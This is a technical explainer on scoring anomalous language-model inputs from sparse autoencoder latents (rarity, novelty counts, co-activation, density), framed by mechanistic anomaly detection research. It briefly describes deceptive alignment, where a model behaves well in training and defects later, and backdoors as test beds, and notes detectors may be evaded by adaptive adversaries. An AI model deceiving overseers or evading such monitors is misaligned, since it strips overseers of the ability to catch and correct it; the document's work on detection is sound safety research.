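# Detecting anomalous inputs from rare latents, rare latent combinations and density on sparse codes

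## Sparse codes, clean data and the idea of an anomaly score

Anomaly detection means finding inputs that differ from the rest without knowing in advance what they will look like. Banks use it on card payments, and engineers use it on turbine vibrations. In principle, it also works on the internal activity of a neural network. A researcher runs the network on a set of clean inputs, records which internal components are active and how often, and then scores each new input by how improbable its active components are.

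The components here come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's internal state as a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each component is either in use or not, so it is easy to count how often each one is used.

### Activations, latents and codes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer updates that vector. The vector at a chosen layer, written $x$, contains the model's activations for the token and has $d$ entries. A single entry of $x$ seldom means much on its own, because models appear to represent more concepts than the vector has entries.

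An SAE tries to unpack them. It has $m$ latents, usually many more than $d$, and each latent comes with a direction in activation space. The full set of latents and directions is the dictionary. The SAE describes $x$ as a sum of a few of these directions, in three steps:

$$\pi = W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}$$

$$z_j = \begin{cases}\max(\pi_j, 0) & \text{if } \pi_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest entries of } \pi\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

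$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first line is the encoder, which gives every latent a raw value, its pre-activation. The second line is the top-k rule, which keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero. The result $z$, with one entry per latent, is the code. The third line is the decoder, which adds up the directions of the remaining latents (the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$), each weighted by its latent's value, to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts the matrices and biases to make the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2$ small over many tokens.

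Suppose a dictionary has five latents and $k = 2$, and the pre-activations for some token are 0.3, 2.1, −0.4, 1.2 and 0.9. The code is then (0, 2.1, 0, 1.2, 0). Its support, the set of active latents, is {2, 4}, and the reconstruction is 2.1 times the second direction plus 1.2 times the fourth, plus the bias. The fifth latent is set to zero despite its pre-activation of 0.9, because two others are larger. Whether a latent fires in a top-k SAE therefore depends partly on the pre-activations of the other latents.

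Makhzani and Frey introduced the keep-the-largest rule in *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013), and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues applied it to large language models in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). The version above, with a bias in the encoder, follows *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026), a paper on SAEs for vision models; Gao and colleagues leave that bias out. Earlier SAEs, which had no top-k rule, set negative pre-activations to zero and added a penalty on the sum of the latent values, which pushes most of them to zero but also shrinks the rest. In those SAEs, the number of active latents, called L0, varies from token to token, and an unusual L0 can itself be a sign of an anomalous input. In a top-k SAE, L0 is practically always $k$, so it can't be used this way.

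A latent is active, or fires, when its value in the code is above zero, which in a top-k SAE means that it survived the selection. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) uses the same criterion but calls latents "features". By convention, every decoder direction also has length one, as in *Beyond the Hard Budget*. Otherwise, one could double a latent's value and halve the length of its direction without changing the reconstruction, so the size of the value would tell us little.

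From here on, the example is a dictionary of 16,384 latents with 64 active on each token. The mean firing rate, which is the share of tokens on which an average latent is active, is 64/16,384, or about 0.4%. Individual latents can fire much more or less often than that.

Real dictionaries are larger. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens. They call a latent dead if it has not activated for 10 million tokens. Up to 90% of latents died when they took no countermeasures. With countermeasures, 7% were dead in the largest dictionary. The reconstruction is also far from perfect. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of the 16-million-latent SAE, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. A score computed only from the code cannot detect anything the SAE drops, and an anomaly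 may leave no trace in what the SAE keeps.

Much of the interest in SAEs comes from the hope that people can interpret the latents. An anomaly score can be computed from how often each latent fires on clean text, without naming the latents. This helps because names can mislead. Gao and colleagues describe an earlier case of a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "any instance of *stop*" scored highly even though it is much too broad.

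### Trusted inputs and two yardsticks

The person building a detector starts with a trusted set, inputs that she has good reason to think are clean. She runs the model and the SAE on them and uses the resulting codes to estimate what is normal. She then needs a function that gives each new input's code a score, higher for stranger codes, and a threshold above which the system raises an alarm. She has no examples of anomalies, so she cannot simply train a classifier to distinguish them from clean inputs.

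A prompt of a thousand tokens yields a thousand sparse codes, and whoever builds the detector has to decide how to get one anomaly score from them. They can score only the last token, average the scores of all the tokens, or take the highest. Averaging can hide an anomaly that affects a single token, while the highest score in a long text will look anomalous for almost any input, even a normal one.

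Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) give an experimental example of a trusted set in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the prompt contains a name from one group and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it contains a name from another. The trusted set holds easy questions with names from the first group. The test set holds hard questions with unseen names from both groups. Even the clean test inputs therefore differ from the trusted ones, much as they would in practice, and a detector that flags every unfamiliar input will raise false alarms.

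Anomalies are needed only to test a score. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly picked anomaly scores higher than a randomly picked normal input, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation. Work on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different source than the training or trusted data, often also reports FPR95. This is the share of OOD inputs that pass as normal when the threshold is set so that 95% of normal inputs pass, so lower values are better.

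Suppose twenty normal inputs have scores of 1 to 20, and five anomalies have scores of 12.5, 18.5, 21, 25 and 30. There are 100 pairs of one anomaly and one normal input. The anomaly at 12.5 scores higher than 12 of the normal inputs, the one at 18.5 scores higher than 18, and the other three score higher than all 20. The anomaly therefore has the higher score in 90 of the 100 pairs, and the AUROC is 0.90. For FPR95, the threshold must accept 19 of the 20 normal inputs, so it is set at 19. The detector misses the two anomalies below that threshold, so FPR95 is 40% even though the AUROC looks fairly good.

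Neither figure depends on how rare anomalies are, but their rarity matters to anyone running the detector. With a million clean inputs and 100 anomalies a day, the detector in the example would raise about 50,000 false alarms and 60 true ones.

### Looking for unusual reasons

The motive for looking for anomalies inside a model, rather than examining its inputs directly, comes from AI safety. In November 2022, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) set out a research plan in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of extracting information that a model holds but does not output.) His example is a machine-learning system that predicts what cameras watching a diamond in a vault will show. The system predicts a picture of a diamond if the diamond stays where it is, but it also does so if a thief swaps in a good fake or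 tampers with the cameras, so the same output can have different causes.

Christiano's plan was to find an explanation of why the model predicts a diamond when the diamond really is there, and then to check whether that explanation still holds on each new input. More formally, let $f(x)$ be some property of the model's output, which varies around its mean $\mathbb{E}[f]$ on the clean data. Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) is the problem of determining, for a new input $x^*$, how much of the deviation $f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$ is due to the normal reasons and how much is due to something new.

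Among the applications, Christiano worried most about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training because that serves its own ends and stops once it sees an opportunity. If a detector flags that moment as unlike anything in the trusted data, the operators can shut the system down and retrain it on the offending case. ARC acknowledges that a temporary shutdown may not be enough when the stakes are high. Christiano proposed backdoors, hidden triggers that someone has deliberately trained into a model, as a test bed because researchers know for certain that two different mechanisms are involved.

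The appeal is the prospect of detecting bad behaviour without having to know exactly what it looks like. Filan (2023) opened a podcast interview with Mark Xu, who worked on the plan with Christiano, by asking whether this is possible. They also discussed the harder question of how an anomaly in the mechanism relates to bad behaviour.

Scores on SAE codes are an easily computed substitute for what Christiano had in mind. They reflect which latents usually fire but don't explain the model's output. Using them this way relies on an assumption, which Johnston and colleagues state as a hypothesis, that anomalous behaviour shows up as a statistical outlier among the network's normal behaviours. The assumption can fail in both directions. A harmless question in Icelandic will activate rare latents if the trusted set is all English, even though the model handles it normally. A model might also reach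 a bad answer through latents that fire often. Christiano also noted that a model can behave normally on an outlier and abnormally on an innocuous input.

### An objection from 2024 and a reply

The idea of using SAE latents to detect anomalies goes back at least to a 2024 discussion on the forum LessWrong, under Charlie Steiner's shortform (a page for brief posts). Steiner thought it was a bad idea. He argued that a dictionary learns from a dataset, so it will have a latent for an anomaly only if that anomaly was in the dataset, and that the anomalies that matter are the ones nobody has seen yet.

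One suggestion in the thread was to watch for inputs that the SAE reconstructs unusually badly, as might be expected if a crucial latent is missing. Erik Jenner, a PhD student in AI safety at UC Berkeley, asked why an SAE should do this better than an ordinary autoencoder, since the method uses the sparse code only to reconstruct the input.

Jenner gave two ways around the objection that do use the code. The first applies when the untrusted data contains some anomalies but one doesn't know which inputs they are. One can train the dictionary on all the data, trusted and untrusted, so that the anomalies may get their own latents, and use the trusted data only to learn which latents are normal. The second applies even when the dictionary was trained only on normal data. Anomalous inputs may activate familiar latents in unfamiliar combinations, and these changed correlations may be easier to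 see between latents than between the raw entries of the activation vector. A reply in the thread called this somewhat plausible but questioned whether it would hold up against anomalies designed by an adversary.

A top-k SAE returns 64 latents for any activation vector, including one unlike anything in its training data, so a truly new concept has to appear as a mixture of old latents, a large reconstruction error, or both. The objection is therefore strongest against methods that rely on a single telltale latent firing, and much weaker against methods that look at combinations of latents. Jenner's first route also requires the anomalies to be in the untrusted data already, probably in some number, before a latent forms around them, so it is little help against a failure that happens for the first time in deployment.

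Johnston and colleagues used a third option, a dictionary trained on the original model before any fine-tuning. A dictionary trained on broad text will have latents for many things that never occur in a narrow trusted set, and when those latents activate, they can signal an anomaly. The dictionary may still miss whatever the fine-tuning added. Both scores they computed from SAE codes treat latents one at a time, so their experiment does not test Jenner's second route.

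Jenner thought there was a decent chance that SAEs would help with anomaly detection if they turned out to be very useful for understanding models. That condition now looks less likely to hold. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind have since made fundamental SAE research a lower priority, partly because linear probes, which are simple classifiers on the raw activations, needed little compute and worked very well. But these probes learn from labelled examples of what they should detect, and anomaly detection has none. The result is therefore a reason to expect less from SAEs here, but it doesn't settle whether they would help.

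### What a score can keep of a code

A workable anomaly score has to discard most of the detail in a token's sparse code. There are more than $10^{180}$ ways to pick 64 latents out of 16,384, so almost every new token, clean or not, will have a support that no trusted token had. Scoring a token by the share of trusted tokens with exactly the same support would therefore give almost every token a score of zero. There are three families of workable scores, which differ in what detail they keep.

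Single-latent rarity scores each active latent separately by how rarely it fires on trusted data, then adds up the results. Co-activation scores detect latents that are individually common but rarely fire together. This is Jenner's second route and the family with the least direct evidence. Density scores treat the whole code, including its activation values, as a point in space and measure how far it lies from where trusted codes usually fall.

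## Scoring by how rarely each latent fires

The simplest score uses nothing but firing rates. Let $p_j$ be the firing rate of latent $j$ on the trusted set, and let $s_j$ be 1 if the latent fires on a new token and 0 if it doesn't. If latents fired independently of each other, like a row of biased coins, the probability of a support would be

$$P(s) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} p_j^{\,s_j}\,(1-p_j)^{1-s_j}$$

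The surprisal of the support is the negative logarithm of this product, which splits into a sum over the active latents and a sum over the inactive ones:

$$-\log P(s) = \sum_{j\ \text{active}} \log\frac{1}{p_j} \;+\; \sum_{j\ \text{inactive}} \log\frac{1}{1-p_j}$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. One extra nat means that the support is about 2.7 times less probable.

In the example dictionary of 16,384 latents, the second sum has 16,320 terms but barely changes from token to token. If every latent had the mean rate of 1/256, each inactive latent would add 0.0039 nats, about 64 nats in total, no matter which latents they were. Dropping this near-constant leaves the Bernoulli surprisal score:

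$$R(s) = \sum_{j\ \text{active}} \log\frac{1}{p_j}$$

The shortcut works badly for latents that fire very often. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) calls a latent dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. A latent with a firing rate of 0.9 has a surprisal of 0.1 nats when it fires and 2.3 nats when it doesn't, but $R$ leaves out the surprisal of latents that don't fire. The exact surprisal takes little more computation. It is the sum of $\log(1/(1-p_j))$ over all latents, which only has to be computed once, plus $\log((1-p_j)/p_j)$ for each active latent.

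For example, inputs A and B might each have four active latents. In A, their firing rates are 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.005, so $R$ = 3.9 + 4.6 + 4.6 + 5.3 = 18.4 nats. In B, they are 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.00001, so $R$ = 3.9 + 4.6 + 4.6 + 11.5 = 24.6 nats. Under the coin model, B's support is about 500 times less probable than A's, entirely because of its rarest latent.

Real latents do not fire independently. The top-k rule alone causes little trouble, because restricting the coin model to supports of size $k$ divides all their probabilities by the same number and leaves their ranking unchanged. Dependence between related concepts is a bigger problem. If two latents with a rate of 0.001 always fire together, their joint surprisal is 6.9 nats, but they add 13.8 to $R$. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that aims for realistic synthetic data, places 10,880 of its 16,384 features in hierarchies,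 so its designers evidently expect such dependence to be common. $R$ can still be useful even though it is not a true log-probability, as long as the alarm threshold comes from the values of $R$ on clean inputs and not from the formula.

### Latents that never fired on the trusted set

A latent with no firings in the trusted set has an estimated rate of zero, and $\log(1/0)$ is infinite. Suppose one replaces the zeros with a tiny number $\varepsilon$. If $N_0$ of the active latents had never fired before, the score becomes

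$$R(s) = N_0 \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} \;+\; \sum_{j\ \text{active, seen before}} \log\frac{1}{p_j}$$

As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the first term dominates the second, so the score ranks inputs by $N_0$, the number of latents that are active on the input but never fired on the trusted set. The other latents only break ties. The novelty count $N_0$ is what remains of the surprisal score if we keep only the latents with an estimated rate of zero.

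Johnston and colleagues call this the "$L_0$ distance" and tried it on their fine-tuned models, with mixed results. Their work, done at EleutherAI, used latents from layers 23 and 29 of Llama 3.1 8B. The method is appealingly simple, since the detector only has to store a list of the latents that have fired. Its drawback is that a latent that fired once on trusted data counts for as little as one that fired a million times.

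Inputs A and B therefore both have a novelty count of 0 if all their latents fired at least once on the trusted set. B's count depends partly on luck, because one of its latents has a rate of 0.00001. That latent fires once in 100,000 tokens on average, so it has a 37% chance of never firing in a trusted set of that size, which would make B's novelty count 1.

A rare latent can also be legitimate. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes a latent that detects a raised hemidiaphragm (one half of the diaphragm sitting too high) and counts it among the most interpretable in its dictionary. That latent was active on only 159 of 500,000 data points, so a trusted set of 1,000 independent data points would have a 73% chance of missing it. The next scan with this ordinary finding would then look novel.

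### Estimating small firing rates

If a latent never fired in $n$ independent trusted inputs, its firing rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. This is the rule of three. A latent with rate $p$ never fires on the $n$ inputs with probability $(1-p)^n$, which equals 0.05 when $p$ is roughly $3/n$. With 1,000 trusted inputs the bound is 0.3%, close to the mean rate of 0.4% in the example dictionary, so a latent that never fired on them may be nearly as common as the average latent.

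The rule covers one latent chosen in advance, but a dictionary has thousands. Painsky (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events*, gives the standard correction for $m$ categories, which raises the 95% bound from $-\log(0.05)/n$ to $-\log(0.05/m)/n$. For 16,384 latents that is $12.7/n$, or 1.3% with 1,000 inputs. He also derives a bound that doesn't grow with the number of categories, but it assumes that each observation belongs to exactly one category, which isn't true of a code with 64 active latents.

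Independence also matters because tokens from the same document share a topic and style. A trusted set of 100 documents with 1,000 tokens each therefore holds much less information about rare latents than 100,000 tokens from separate documents would.

The easiest way to avoid infinite scores is additive smoothing. If latent $j$ fired on $c_j$ of $n$ trusted inputs, one pretends to have seen $a$ extra firings and $a$ extra silences:

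$$\hat p_j = \frac{c_j + a}{n + 2a}$$

With Laplace's choice of $a = 1$, a latent that never fired in $n$ = 1,000 trusted inputs gets a rate of about 0.001 and adds 6.9 nats to $R$. With a million trusted inputs, it adds 13.8 nats. The penalty should grow with the trusted set, because not firing in a million inputs is much stronger evidence of rarity than not firing in a thousand.

In a large dictionary, though, the invented firings add up. With 1,000 trusted inputs and $a = 1$, the smoothed rates in the example sum to 80, although only 64 latents fire on each token. Painsky notes that such estimators do quite poorly when there are many categories relative to the number of observations, and SAEs often have more latents than the trusted set has inputs.

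I. J. Good and Alan Turing found a better approach while working on the Enigma cipher in the Second World War. They used the categories that appeared exactly once to estimate the total probability of those that never appeared. Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2019), in *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models*, extended this to observations with several features at once, assuming the same independent coins as above. Translated into latents, the quantity of interest is the unseen mass

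$$M_n = \sum_{j:\ c_j = 0} p_j$$

This is the number of never-seen latents that the next clean input will activate on average, or in other words the expected novelty count of a clean input. If $K_1$ is the number of latents that fired on exactly one trusted input, the estimate is

$$\hat M_n = \frac{K_1}{n}$$

We can see why this works by removing one trusted input and treating it as new. The latents that only it activated then count as novel. Doing this for each of the $n$ inputs in turn gives $K_1$ novel latents in total, an average of $K_1/n$ per input.

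Suppose all latents in the example dictionary fire at the mean rate of 1/256 and there are 1,000 trusted inputs. About 330 latents will never have fired, and about 1,280 will have fired exactly once. A new clean input will then have an average novelty count of 1.28. The typical error of this estimate is at most about 0.36 latents, according to the error bound of Ayed and colleagues. Dividing the unseen mass of 1.28 equally among the unseen latents gives each the correct rate of 0.0039, while Laplace's rule gives each only a quarter of that.

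Real dictionaries have long tails of rare latents, so the same trusted set would usually miss far more latents than it would if they all fired at equal rates. Splitting the unseen mass equally is also crude when some unseen latents are dead and others are just uncommon.

A novelty count is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the normal count for a trusted set of that size. Subtracting $K_1/n$ from every input's count doesn't change AUROC, which depends only on the ranking, but it shows roughly where clean inputs lie. Good–Turing also assumes that new clean inputs come from the same source as the trusted ones. The clean test prompts of Johnston and colleagues are harder than the trusted ones and use other names, so they will probably activate more unseen latents than $K_1/n$ predicts. Measuring how many more requires held-out clean inputs that resemble those in deployment.

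### Combining the latents of one token

$R$ sums the surprisals of the active latents, but one could instead take the largest. Which is better depends on what anomalies look like. Suppose that on clean tokens the surprisals of the 64 active latents are roughly normal and independent, with mean 5 nats and standard deviation 1.5 nats. Their sum then has mean 320 and standard deviation 12, and the largest is usually around 8.5.

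If an anomaly replaces one ordinary latent with one that scores 11.5 nats, like the rarest in input B, the sum rises by 6.5 nats. That is about half a standard deviation, which is too little to notice, but the maximum rises from 8.5 to 11.5 nats and is clearly unusual. If instead each of the 64 latents scores 0.6 nats higher than usual, the sum rises by 38 nats, more than three standard deviations, while the maximum rises by only 0.6 and still looks ordinary.

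Scoring by the maximum can cause many false alarms when the dictionary is large. A particular latent with a rate of 0.00001 almost never fires, but a dictionary may have 10,000 such latents. About one clean token in ten will then activate at least one of them and set off an alarm set at 11.5 nats. The false-alarm rate depends on how often clean tokens activate any latent that rare, which again has to be measured on clean data.

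We usually don't know whether an anomalous input will activate one very rare latent or many mildly rare ones. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, studied this problem for many statistical tests, of which a small, unknown fraction have a real effect. Each test yields a p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if there is no real effect. The name "higher criticism" comes from the statistician John Tukey, who told of a young psychologist proud of getting 11 significant results at the 5% level from 250 tests, when chance alone would produce 12.5 on average.

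Tukey's remedy was to compare the number of significant results with the number expected by chance. Donoho and Jin do this at many significance levels and keep the largest discrepancy. With $L$ tests and $p_{(i)}$ as the $i$-th smallest p-value, the statistic is

$$HC = \max_{i \le \alpha_0 L}\; \sqrt{L}\;\frac{i/L - p_{(i)}}{\sqrt{p_{(i)}\,(1-p_{(i)})}}$$

where $\alpha_0$ limits the search to the smaller p-values. They show that, for a very long list, the maximum is as good as any method if at most about $L^{1/4}$ tests have an effect. Between $L^{1/4}$ and $L^{1/2}$ it can miss effects that higher criticism detects. The classical method of adding up the logarithms of the p-values, due to Ronald Fisher, fails in both ranges. With $L$ = 16,384 the two boundaries are at 11 and 128 tests. These are results about limits, and Donoho and Jin themselves warn that faint effects may need enormous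 samples, so they are only a rough guide for a code with 64 active latents.

The formula needs adjusting for latents, since it assumes that p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. A latent that is either on or off has a p-value equal to its firing rate when on and 1 when off. Instead, let $A(t)$ be the number of active latents with a firing rate of at most $t$. On clean tokens its mean $E(t)$ is the sum of those latents' rates, and under the coin model its variance $V(t)$ is the sum of $p_j(1-p_j)$. The score is then

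$$\max_t\; \frac{A(t) - E(t)}{\sqrt{V(t)}}$$

With the 10,000 latents above, $E(t)$ is 0.1 at $t$ = 0.00001. One active latent from this group gives a value of 2.8, and three give 9.2. The score thus accounts for how many rare latents there are, unlike the plain maximum.

One extremely rare latent can still dominate. If the rarest latent in the dictionary has a firing rate of one in a hundred million, its firing alone gives a value of 10,000. Donoho and Jin found the same weakness in their statistic and recommend a version that leaves out p-values below $1/L$. The equivalent for latents would be to start the search at a $t$ where $E(t)$ is not tiny.

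Subset scanning, another compromise, looks for the group of units that is jointly most anomalous. Cintas, Speakman and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks via Subset Scanning of Autoencoder Activations and Reconstruction Error*, applied it to ordinary image autoencoders, whose nodes are not sparse latents. They recorded each node's activations on 7,000 clean images. A node's p-value for a new image is the share of clean images with an activation at least as high, after adding one to both the count and the total so that it can never be zero. The method sorts the p-values and scores ever larger groups, starting with the smallest p-value. For a single image, their scoring function reduces to

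$$\max_k\; k \,\log\frac{1}{p_{(k)}}$$

This is the size of the group times the surprisal of its least surprising member. With firing rates as p-values, the rules give the following scores:

| Score | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of surprisals | 18.4 | 24.6 |
| Largest surprisal | 5.3 | 11.5 |
| Subset scan | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| Novelty count, all latents seen | 0 | 0 |

The subset scan gives both inputs the same score because the best group in each contains all four latents, and the most common of the four has a rate of 0.02 in both. The algorithm of Cintas and colleagues also excludes p-values above a cap. A cap of 0.006 would leave only the rarest latent in each input, and the scan would match the maximum. Unlike firing rates, their p-values show when a common latent fires unusually strongly.

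They tested the method on adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to fool a classifier. For one attack on pictures of clothing, the AUROC was 0.964 in the autoencoder's first layer, 0.519 in the second convolutional layer and 0.403 in the fourth. The last figure means altered images looked more normal than clean ones. The researchers attribute this to the deeper layers mapping altered images back to the expected distribution. When 9% of the autoencoder's training images were adversarial, the first-layer AUROC fell to 0.823. *Identifying Audio Adversarial Examples via Anomalous Pattern Detection* (2020) used subset scanning on audio and cautions that an attacker who knows the technique may be able to adapt to it.

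Which rule works best on SAE codes is an open question. Johnston and colleagues computed only the novelty count and a diagonal Mahalanobis distance from their codes, so their experiments do not compare the sum, the maximum and higher criticism.

### Correcting for L0 and text length

In an SAE without a fixed $k$, the sum grows with L0. At 5 nats per latent, an ordinary token with 90 active latents scores about 450, while one with 40 scores about 200. A token with 40 much rarer latents, at 10 nats each, would still score only 400. If L0 varies for harmless reasons, the sum mostly measures L0.

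Dividing by L0 gives the mean surprisal per active latent and removes most of the bias, but not all of it. The mean of 40 surprisals fluctuates more than the mean of 90, so tokens with few active latents would fill both ends of the ranking. A better correction compares each token with trusted tokens of similar L0:

$$z = \frac{R - \mu(\text{L0})}{\sigma(\text{L0})}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $R$ among those tokens. The novelty count needs the same standardization, because a token with more active latents has more chances to activate an unseen one. L0 is worth keeping as a separate score.

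Text length causes a similar bias when a text's score is the highest score among its tokens. Suppose one clean token in 1,000 exceeds some threshold. If tokens were independent, 10% of clean 100-token texts would exceed it, and 63% of clean 1,000-token texts would.

The correction is to ask how surprising the maximum is for a text of that length. If a share $F(r)$ of clean tokens scores below $r$, the chance that a clean text of $T$ tokens has a maximum of $r$ or more is

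$$1 - F(r)^{T}$$

and this probability, unlike the raw maximum, is comparable across lengths. Neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores, so the formula exaggerates the number of independent chances in a long text. Comparing each text with trusted texts of about the same length avoids this assumption.

Either way, the correction needs a lot of clean data. If only 1% of clean 1,000-token texts are to raise a false alarm, only about one clean token in 100,000 can exceed the threshold. By the rule of three, confirming a rate that low takes 300,000 independent clean tokens with none above the threshold.

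### Why a typical input is not the most probable one

An unusually low score can also indicate an anomaly, although we have treated low scores as normal so far. Under the coin model, the most probable support is the empty one, provided that every latent fires less than half the time. With all rates at 1/256, the full surprisal of the empty support is about 64 nats, against about 419 for a support of 64 latents. Yet a clean token would almost never have an empty support, because there is only one, while there are so many supports of about 64 latents that together they make up nearly all the probability. In a top-k SAE, the most probable support consists of the 64 most common latents, and clean tokens will hardly ever have exactly that combination either.

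Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) took up this problem in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, after a puzzling result with image models. A model trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher probability to pictures of house numbers than to its own training images. Another model, trained on pictures of clothing, assigned its highest probability to an all-black image, which it was never observed to generate. They conjecture that this happens because the region where a model's samples typically fall can differ from the region where its density is highest. For example, a $d$-dimensional Gaussian with unit variance has its highest density at the mean, but nearly all samples lie about $\sqrt{d}$ away from it.

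Their test therefore flags inputs with too little surprisal as well as those with too much. For a text of $T$ tokens with surprisals $r_1, \dots, r_T$, it checks whether

$$\left|\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} r_i - H\,\right| > \epsilon$$

where $H$ is the average surprisal of clean data. Nalisnick and colleagues got markedly better detection when they estimated $H$ from the training set than from samples generated by the model. For the threshold $\epsilon$, they drew many random samples of size $T$ from held-out clean data, computed the left-hand side for each, and took a high percentile of the results.

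Held-out data also matters because latents may not fire independently. The average surprisal of the trusted set is the same either way, since it depends only on the individual firing rates. But if many latents fire together, the surprisal of clean tokens varies more than the coin model predicts, and a threshold derived from the formula would cause too many false alarms.

With SAE codes, the lower side of the test would flag a token whose active latents are all extremely common. In the earlier example, where clean sums averaged 320 with a standard deviation of 12, a token scoring 250 would be nearly six standard deviations below the mean, but a one-sided score would rank it among the most normal inputs.

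The test can't detect an anomaly whose surprisal is typical, as Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge. An input can have 64 active latents with ordinary firing rates and a total surprisal of exactly 320, yet combine latents that never fired together on any trusted token. No rule for combining the rarities of individual latents will separate it from a clean input.

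## Scoring by which latents fire together

*Beauty and Brains* (Bertens, Vreeken and Siebes, 2015) gives an example of an unusual combination of common habits. Roughly half the people in a population drink Coca-Cola, roughly half drink Pepsi, and almost nobody drinks both. The coin model can't pick out someone who drinks both, because with two rates of one half it gives every combination of the two drinks the same probability, 1/4.

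In an SAE, an unusual combination could be a latent for cooking instructions firing together with one for court judgments. Jenner hoped to detect this kind of combination, but most combinations in a large dictionary are unfamiliar simply because the trusted set is too small to contain them.

### Lift, pointwise mutual information and phi

Let $p_{ij}$ be the share of trusted tokens on which latents $i$ and $j$ both fire. Lift compares it with the share we would expect if the two were independent, and pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of lift:

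$$\text{lift}_{ij} = \frac{p_{ij}}{p_i\,p_j}, \qquad \text{PMI}_{ij} = \log \text{lift}_{ij}$$

Independent latents have a lift of 1 and a PMI of 0. Latents that never fire together have a lift of 0 and a PMI of minus infinity. If 500 of 1,000 people drink Coke, 500 drink Pepsi and one person drinks both, the lift is 0.001/0.25 = 0.004 and the PMI is −5.5 nats.

The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two on/off variables:

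$$\varphi_{ij} = \frac{p_{ij} - p_i\,p_j}{\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)\,p_j(1-p_j)}}$$

For the two drinks, phi is −0.996, close to the minimum of −1. With sparse latents, however, phi is nearly useless for finding pairs that fire together less often than chance. Two latents with firing rates of 0.01 that never fire together have a phi of only −0.01, because neither fires on 98% of tokens. If they always fired together, their phi would be 1.

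Lift has the opposite weakness. If two latents with firing rates of 0.0001 fire together on a single token in a million, perhaps by accident, their lift is already 100.

### Rare-combination scores from data mining

Researchers in data mining met this kind of anomaly long before SAEs, in tables of records such as customs declarations or purchases. The standard approach was to fit a probability model to the records and flag the least probable ones. Das and Schneider (2007), in *Detecting Anomalous Records in Categorical Data Sets*, object that this often picks out records that merely contain a rare value. They compare the probability of a combination of values with the probabilities of its parts:

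$$r(a,b) = \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are a record's values on two subsets of its attributes, so $r$ is the lift of the combination, and a low $r$ marks an anomaly. A rare value of $a$ makes both the numerator and the denominator small, so it doesn't lower $r$ by itself. Das and Schneider report that their approach detected anomalies better than the standard one on real and partly synthetic data.

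Bertens and colleagues work with "transactions", which are sets of items like the contents of a shopping basket, and with patterns, which are groups of items that recur across transactions. They score a transaction $t$ by its most unexpected pair of patterns:

$$\text{score}(t) = \max_{X,\,Y \subseteq t}\; \log\frac{P(X)\,P(Y)}{P(XY)}$$

This is the most negative PMI in the transaction, with its sign reversed. An SAE code fits the format if we treat each token as a transaction and each active latent as an item.

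To test the score, they generated data sets of 5,000 to 20,000 transactions and planted two patterns in each, with each pattern present in 20% of transactions but the two together in only one. Their score ranked that transaction first in all five settings, with ten runs of each. OC³, an established method, scores a transaction by how well common patterns compress it. In one setting, it gave the planted transaction an average rank of 2,420 out of 5,000, roughly where a random ordering would put it.

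A rare combination can be harmless. On census records of 48,842 people, the top-ranked record belonged to a woman listed as a husband and the next three to men listed as wives, presumably because of data-entry errors. In a table of 101 animals, the platypus ranked first, as the only egg-laying mammal in the table. Among 859 abstracts from a data-mining conference, the top one combined "pattern mining" with "training", which here meant physical exercise.

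*Efficiently Discovering Unexpected Pattern Co-Occurrences* (Bertens, Vreeken and Siebes, 2017) later presented UpC, an algorithm for finding such anomalies quickly. The patterns planted in the 2015 experiments were far more common than most latents. Two patterns that each occur in 20% of 5,000 transactions should co-occur 200 times by chance, so a single co-occurrence stands out. When Bertens and colleagues varied the patterns' frequency, detection was perfect only above a certain level.

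### Counting pairs in a large dictionary

The example dictionary of 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs, and a token with 64 active latents activates 2,016 of them. One million trusted tokens give about 2 billion co-firings, an average of about 15 per pair. If all latents fired independently at the mean rate, only about 40 of the 134 million pairs would never fire together.

When firing rates are unequal, though, the co-firings are concentrated in pairs of common latents. The table shows how much we can infer when a pair never fires together on a million independent tokens. The last column applies the rule of three to the co-firing rate.

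| Firing rates | Expected co-firings | Chance of none if independent | Upper 95% bound on lift if none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.01 | 100 | practically 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.01 and 0.0001 | 1 | 37% | 3 |
| 0.0001 and 0.0001 | 0.01 | 99% | 300 |

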